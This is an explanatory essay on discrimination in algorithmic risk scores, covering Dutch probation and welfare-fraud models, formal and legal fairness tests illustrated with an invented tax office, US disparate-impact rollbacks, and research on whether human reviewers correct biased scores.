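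The inspectorate criticises this way of removing an input and recommends retraining the whole model. Retraining makes sense because the Swedish data date from 2001 to 2009 and the tool now assesses Dutch suspects who have not been convicted. But if the new model never receives migration background, its other inputs may partly substitute for it, as the postcode did in the tax office, a problem that averaging avoids.

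The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies neighbourhood and income, both inputs to the probation service's tool, as likely proxies for race or nationality, which authorities may use only under strict conditions. The probation service replied that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The inspectorate counted this against the input, because something with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially. Two points can still matter to someone near a threshold. A training podcast suggested that staff who disagreed with a low rating check whether the score was one or two points short of medium.

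In March 2026 the government confirmed to parliament that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending (Tweede Kamer, 2026). That makes the inputs useful, but it doesn't show that their usefulness justifies the disadvantage to people with a migration background.

The inspectorate also found programming errors. The software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so it underestimated the risk of people in detention and overestimated the risk of everyone else. It also used the wrong weight for drug misuse. Together with the omitted inputs, these errors changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of simulated cases and for violent reoffending in about 6%. The simulation counted each of 2.9 million possible combinations of answers once, however rare, so the share of real people affected may have been higher or lower.

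The inspectorate writes that OxRec at first sight fits the EU's definition of a banned system, but considers it permitted because the probation officer's final assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The same report contains evidence of how much officers relied on the tool. They agreed with its result in 78% of cases, and the training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Agreement doesn't prove that officers deferred to OxRec, since they may have reached the same view independently, but some told the inspectorate that it could decide doubtful cases.

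Lawyers also disagree about whether a fixed statistical formula like OxRec counts as AI. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues examine this question in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* If OxRec does count, the inspectorate expects most of the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply to it from August 2030.

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. It intends to resume once it has made improvements, including a study of possible discrimination, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Until then, officers assess the risk themselves and a colleague checks their work. The ministry has promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

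### Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have also used scores to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud, much as the invented tax office does. Rotterdam used such a model from 2017 to 2021. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained it and reported in 2023 that it had 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of people, as well as facts about finances and earlier contact with the welfare office. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations, so it learned to predict fraud from data on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate.

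The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used far fewer inputs to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. It considered type of education, age and the distance between the student's registered address and their parents' address. Distance has fairly close evidential proximity, since a false address is more plausible a few streets away than across the country. But students from some communities more often live near their parents for legitimate reasons. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination in these checks.

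Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in June 2025 that Amsterdam had tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and used 15 inputs. One input, the applicant's assets, is closely connected with whether the application is correct, because people with too much money don't qualify. Two others, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file, are much less directly connected with it.

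The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which reduced the difference in their tests. But in a 2023 trial on about 1,600 real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam then abandoned it. The training data came from only about 3,400 earlier investigations, so the failure doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible.

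Even a program meant to help people can affect whose conduct officials record. The Dutch benefits agency uses one to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them after the program identified them. Colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes. Fraud investigators could therefore learn things about a parent who accepted the offer that they would not learn about a parent the program had overlooked.

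## What could a rule test instead of asking for the sole basis?

A sole-basis rule lets the invented tax office use birthplace to decide which people with an income mismatch to investigate. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed other tests, which differ in what they forbid and in what an auditor must know to apply them. The office could choose taxpayers in three ways at its 35% threshold (the postcode figures are rounded).

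| | Mismatch and birthplace | Mismatch and postcode | Mismatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 264 | 258 | 471 |
| Frauds found, out of 300 | 120 | 114 | 180 |
| Honest people investigated in group A | 0 | 15 | 147 |
| Honest people investigated in group B | 144 | 130 | 144 |

### Requiring evidence before the score

A rule could bar the office from scoring anyone until it has recorded a fact linked to that person's conduct. The exclusion at the end of the EU ban on crime prediction works roughly like this. An auditor needs only dated records showing that someone recorded the fact before the program ran, so the vendor can keep its model secret.

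This rule would settle the doubtful case of taxpayers without a mismatch. An office with staff to spare could no longer pick people from group B whose returns show nothing wrong. But the office also could not use a score to find the 120 people who committed fraud without leaving a mismatch.

But the rule doesn't restrict what happens next. Suppose the office finds the 471 mismatches and only then runs a model that uses both mismatch and birthplace. Everyone the model scores has a mismatch, so only birthplace can separate them. The office investigates the same 264 people as before, because nobody without a mismatch came near 35%.

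The office could also satisfy the rule with a fact that is true of nearly everyone. If it counted a difference of one euro as a mismatch, perhaps 95% of people who committed fraud and 80% of honest taxpayers would have one. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, lower than the 1.35 for being born in region B. So the rule would have to require a minimum strength of evidence as well as a close connection with the conduct.

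### Neutralising the trait

A decisive-factor rule, as courts usually apply it, forbids any result that would change if only the trait changed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) states a common definition of a biased decision in the same terms. To apply this test, an auditor has to be able to run the model but does not have to understand it.

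If the tax office uses birthplace as an input, the test finds 471 biased decisions. The 264 people under investigation would not be investigated if they had been born in region A, and the other 207 would be if they had been born in region B. If the office uses postcode instead of birthplace, the test finds no biased decisions.

Sonna and Grastien prove that this weakness is general. Wherever some fact can reveal the trait, someone can build two programs that treat every real person identically, even though one passes the test and the other fails it. In their credit data, for example, no single woman wanted a car loan. Suppose one program approves single people who want a car loan and another approves single men who want a car loan. Both approve the same applicants, but changing an applicant's sex alters the result only in the program that mentions men.

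Their remedy is to look at the facts that are enough to guarantee a result. If all the real people who share those facts also share the protected trait, the decision can count as biased even though nobody mentioned the trait. This test catches the program that approves single people who want a car. It doesn't catch the tax office's use of postcode, because the test requires certainty and the postcode is right 92% of the time. About 21 of the 258 people on that list come from group A.

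A better test is for an auditor to compare the office's list with the list from a model that averages out birthplace after training, as Yang and Dobbie did with race. This neutralised model would select all 471 people with a mismatch, so the list of 264 and the list of 258 would both fail the test. The auditor has to compare whole lists because an honest woman in group B would still be investigated under the neutralised model, so a rule that considered only her own result would give her no remedy.

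Retraining a model requires its training data and everyone's region of birth, and outsiders rarely get either. Private companies supply most of the tools that American state governments use to predict reoffending, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In *Flores v. Stanford*, a case about parole in New York, an expert witness could examine COMPAS only under strict confidentiality. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rules about inputs are hard to check and that testing outcomes is more practical, at least in the short run.

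### Blocking causal paths

Changing one entry in a file ignores everything that the trait may have caused earlier in the person's life. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a criterion that includes those effects:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the trait, X is everything else the office knows about the person, and Ŷ is the decision. The arrow in A←a′ means setting the trait to another value and letting all its effects change with it. The decision is fair if its probability would stay the same after this change.

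To apply the criterion, an auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The auditor uses the person's file to estimate the background circumstances that the trait did not cause, then changes the trait, recalculates everything it affects and runs the decision again. If being born in region B makes people likely to live in a certain postcode, a score that uses the postcode will fail.

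A score that uses only the mismatch can also fail the criterion. Suppose growing up in region B causes the extra fraud there, so that 100 of the 200 people in group B who cheated would have been honest if they had been born in region A. Sixty of those 100 have a mismatch, and about three would have had one anyway through an employer's mistake. The other 57 would not have been investigated. The score therefore fails the criterion because it catches 57 people who did commit fraud.

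*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers a way round this by letting a rule-maker label some facts as "resolving", which means that the trait influences them in a way the rule-maker accepts. The trait may then affect the decision only through those facts. In the paper's example, women apply more often to university departments that reject most applicants. If the choice of department is resolving, a lower admission rate for women that results from it is not discrimination. Tax legislators could likewise label undeclared income as resolving, but not residence.

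Of the formal criteria, this one comes closest to the distinction between conduct and traits. But the mathematics doesn't determine which facts are resolving. Someone has to decide that, and the decision requires settling most of the moral argument.

Kilbertus and colleagues also define proxy discrimination causally: it occurs if setting a proxy to a different value would change the decision. Weerts and colleagues point out that this includes changes caused by the proxy's effects on other inputs. In their hypothetical example, a hiring model gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Because people who study software engineering start programming earlier, changing an applicant's degree subject would also change their years of experience. The model could therefore discriminate through degree subject while hardly using it.

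The definition covers only proxies that the trait itself influences. In another example by Weerts and colleagues, education affects both religious belief and vocabulary. A hiring program that rewards certain words could then disadvantage believers, but the definition would not apply because vocabulary would not be an effect of religion.

All these criteria depend on a causal graph that data alone usually can't establish. Two experts might agree on every number in the tax office's records and still disagree about whether region B causes fraud or poor parents tend to live there and raise children who cheat. On the first expert's graph, 57 people would have escaped investigation, but none would have if parental poverty explains everything.

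### Can anyone vary a person's race?

A deeper objection is that some traits have no well-defined alternative value. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something counts as a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, and nobody can assign people a race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann gives a different reason in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that neighbourhood, speech and the way others treat a person are part of what being Black means in the United States, so nobody could switch a person's race while holding the rest constant. An auditor who holds these things fixed leaves out much of what race is, but changing them all leaves little of the original person to compare.

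Researchers can avoid part of the problem by varying what a decision-maker sees. Changing the name on a résumé is a clear experiment, which is partly why Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies. But such an experiment measures the response to a name and can't show how race affected the schooling and jobs listed on the résumé.

Birthplace seems easier to vary, since anyone might have been born elsewhere, but it can be varied in more than one way. If a taxpayer's mother had only been visiting region A on the day of the birth, the taxpayer would have grown up in the same family in region B and would probably file the same return. The figure of 57 is based on changing the whole upbringing. Legislators who adopted a causal criterion would have to specify which comparison they meant.

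### Justifying an inference in advance

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that data-protection law gives people more control over the data they hand over than over the conclusions organisations draw from it. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputations or are hard to verify, and that organisations use for important decisions.

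Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge an inference as unreasonable. The right would not depend on any protected characteristic, so it would also help someone whom a program marked down for being left-handed.

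An auditor would start with a written justification and test results, which is more than auditors usually have. Under the duty, the Dutch probation service would have had to measure discrimination before using OxRec, which could have exposed some of the tool's problems years earlier. The duty would probably also stop the tax office from buying an "honesty score" whose accuracy nobody could check.

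Birthplace is a harder case because the tax office can easily show that it predicts fraud, but can't use statistics to show that it is an acceptable basis for suspicion, which was the original disagreement. The office would also write its own justification, so the duty may be only a formality unless a court or regulator can reject a bad justification before the program runs.

### Judging the results

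An outcome test examines a model's effects on each group, regardless of how the model works. In the United States, the theory of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision on employment, and Congress wrote the theory into statute in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Details vary between fields, but according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the person complaining must generally show that a particular practice caused a significant disadvantage to a protected group. If the practice serves a legitimate goal, that person must also identify a less discriminatory way to achieve it.

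This test detects the effect of the postcode without anyone having to find it inside the model. Honest people in group B have a 2.7% chance of investigation under the postcode method, compared with 0.3% in group A. An auditor needs only a list of the people investigated, their regions and the outcomes.

Whether a disparity appears, however, depends on which people are compared. With the mismatch-only method, the office investigates 3% of honest people in each group, so there is no disparity among them. Among all taxpayers, it investigates 5.3% of group B and 4.1% of group A. The figures for honest people are the fairer comparison, but a real office would need random audits to obtain them.

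Comparisons with people the authorities left alone also matter in constitutional law. Nguyen and colleagues cite *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), in which the Supreme Court required defendants who allege racial bias in prosecution to show that "similarly situated individuals of a different race were not prosecuted". The tax office's 207 uninvestigated people in group A would be ideal evidence, but only the office knows who they are.

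Even a large disparity can be lawful if the practice is justified. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that no other feasible method keeps passengers safe.

Whether the tax office has a less discriminatory alternative to the postcode depends on how many investigations its staff can carry out. If they can investigate all 471 people with a mismatch, the office will find 66 more frauds than it does using the postcode and treat honest people in both groups alike. If they can investigate only 258, choosing them at random from the 471 will find about 15 fewer frauds than using the postcode. A rule requiring an alternative to be equally effective would then let the office keep using the postcode. The person complaining might do better to propose a different procedure, such as writing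 to all 471 people to ask for their payslips and investigating only those who can't explain the difference.

Learned models offer more room for such alternatives than the example suggests. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but affect groups differently. They propose requiring companies to search for the less discriminatory ones, since outsiders can't do so without the data. But a model that looks fairer on the data used to choose it may be no fairer for new people.

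### How far US agencies have withdrawn disparate-impact rules

American federal agencies have dropped most of their own rules of this kind since 2025. President Trump's April 2025 order made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

The change is greatest for programmes that receive federal money. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Labor Department repealed its Title VI provisions on 1 July 2026, after the Justice and Transportation departments had repealed theirs. The Department of Education (2026) published its repeal on 24 July. The health department issued its own the same day, without public comment and with immediate effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program adds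 the departments of the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture, bringing the total to at least eight departments.

After these repeals, a person harmed by a state programme's postcode model generally has to prove intent under Title VI, though unequal results can still help to prove it. The Department of Justice (2025) relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The Court also held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce an agency's disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

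In employment, the statute still contains the test, and private lawsuits continue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, has largely stopped enforcing the test. A statement from the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott refers to reports in September 2025 that the EEOC would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. According to its press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, and the person complaining must identify an equally effective alternative.

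The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also voted 2–1 to advance a plan to end employers' reports on workforce demographics. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the vote does not itself abolish the reports. If the reports end, outsiders will lose data they need to detect unequal results.

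The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from its rules for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies have sued. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) says the plaintiffs' work includes helping lenders find bias in machine-learning models. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026.

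The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its rules on discriminatory effects. Liability for those effects would remain, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes. State laws also remain. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

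The administration mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to consider race. For example, if the tax office feared liability for the gap between 5.3% and 4.1%, it could close the gap by dropping 57 people in group B who have a mismatch, purely because of where they were born. But replacing the postcode list with all 471 mismatches also reduces the disparity, without anyone looking at a birthplace. This danger arises when a rule treats every gap as unlawful, which the American test has never done.

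The Supreme Court will soon consider the reverse case, an alleged discriminatory purpose without a disproportionate effect. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the school district designed neutral admission rules for four selective schools to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. A court dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the justices will decide whether proof of intentional discrimination requires disproportionate harm. If it doesn't, a model could be unlawful because of its designers' purpose even when its results don't differ across groups.

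### The tests applied to the tax office

The table assumes that people born in region B tend to stay in the postcode.

| Rule | Mismatch and birthplace | Mismatch and postcode | Mismatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits may not be the sole basis | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A mismatch must come before the score | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing birthplace alone may not change the result | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
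| The list must match that of a neutralised model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Birthplace may not affect the result by any causal path | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if birthplace causes fraud |
| Birthplace may affect the result only through undeclared income | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The office must justify its inference in advance | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges | Probably allowed |
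| No less discriminatory method may work as well | Depends on staff | Depends on staff | Probably allowed |

Requiring a mismatch first gives the same answers as the sole-basis rule for all three methods. It would be more useful combined with neutralisation, since the mismatch requirement would protect people whose returns show nothing wrong and neutralisation would stop birthplace from affecting who is chosen from the rest.

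### Do human reviewers correct scores?

Several of these rules, like the EU ban and Article 22 of the GDPR, rely on a person to catch the program's mistakes. Experiments give little support for this when the reviewer has only the file and the score. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The scores also led them to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

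Professional experience may not do much to help people resist biased recommendations. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed the advice of a discriminatory program as often as that of a program designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

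Reviewers did better at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used risk scores to help decide whether to investigate a call. A software fault had made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff had evidence that did not come from the score, because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history.

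People also override scores for their own reasons. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia were often lenient with young defendants whom a sentencing tool rated as high-risk. People who think youth makes an offender less culpable may welcome this leniency, but the same discretion allows a judge to be harsher with people of a certain race.

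A tax inspector with payslips resembles the hotline staff more than the online workers. Given time, the inspector could clear many of the 144 honest people in group B whom the program selected. But the inspector would never open the files of the 207 people in group A with the same mismatch, because the program did not select them.
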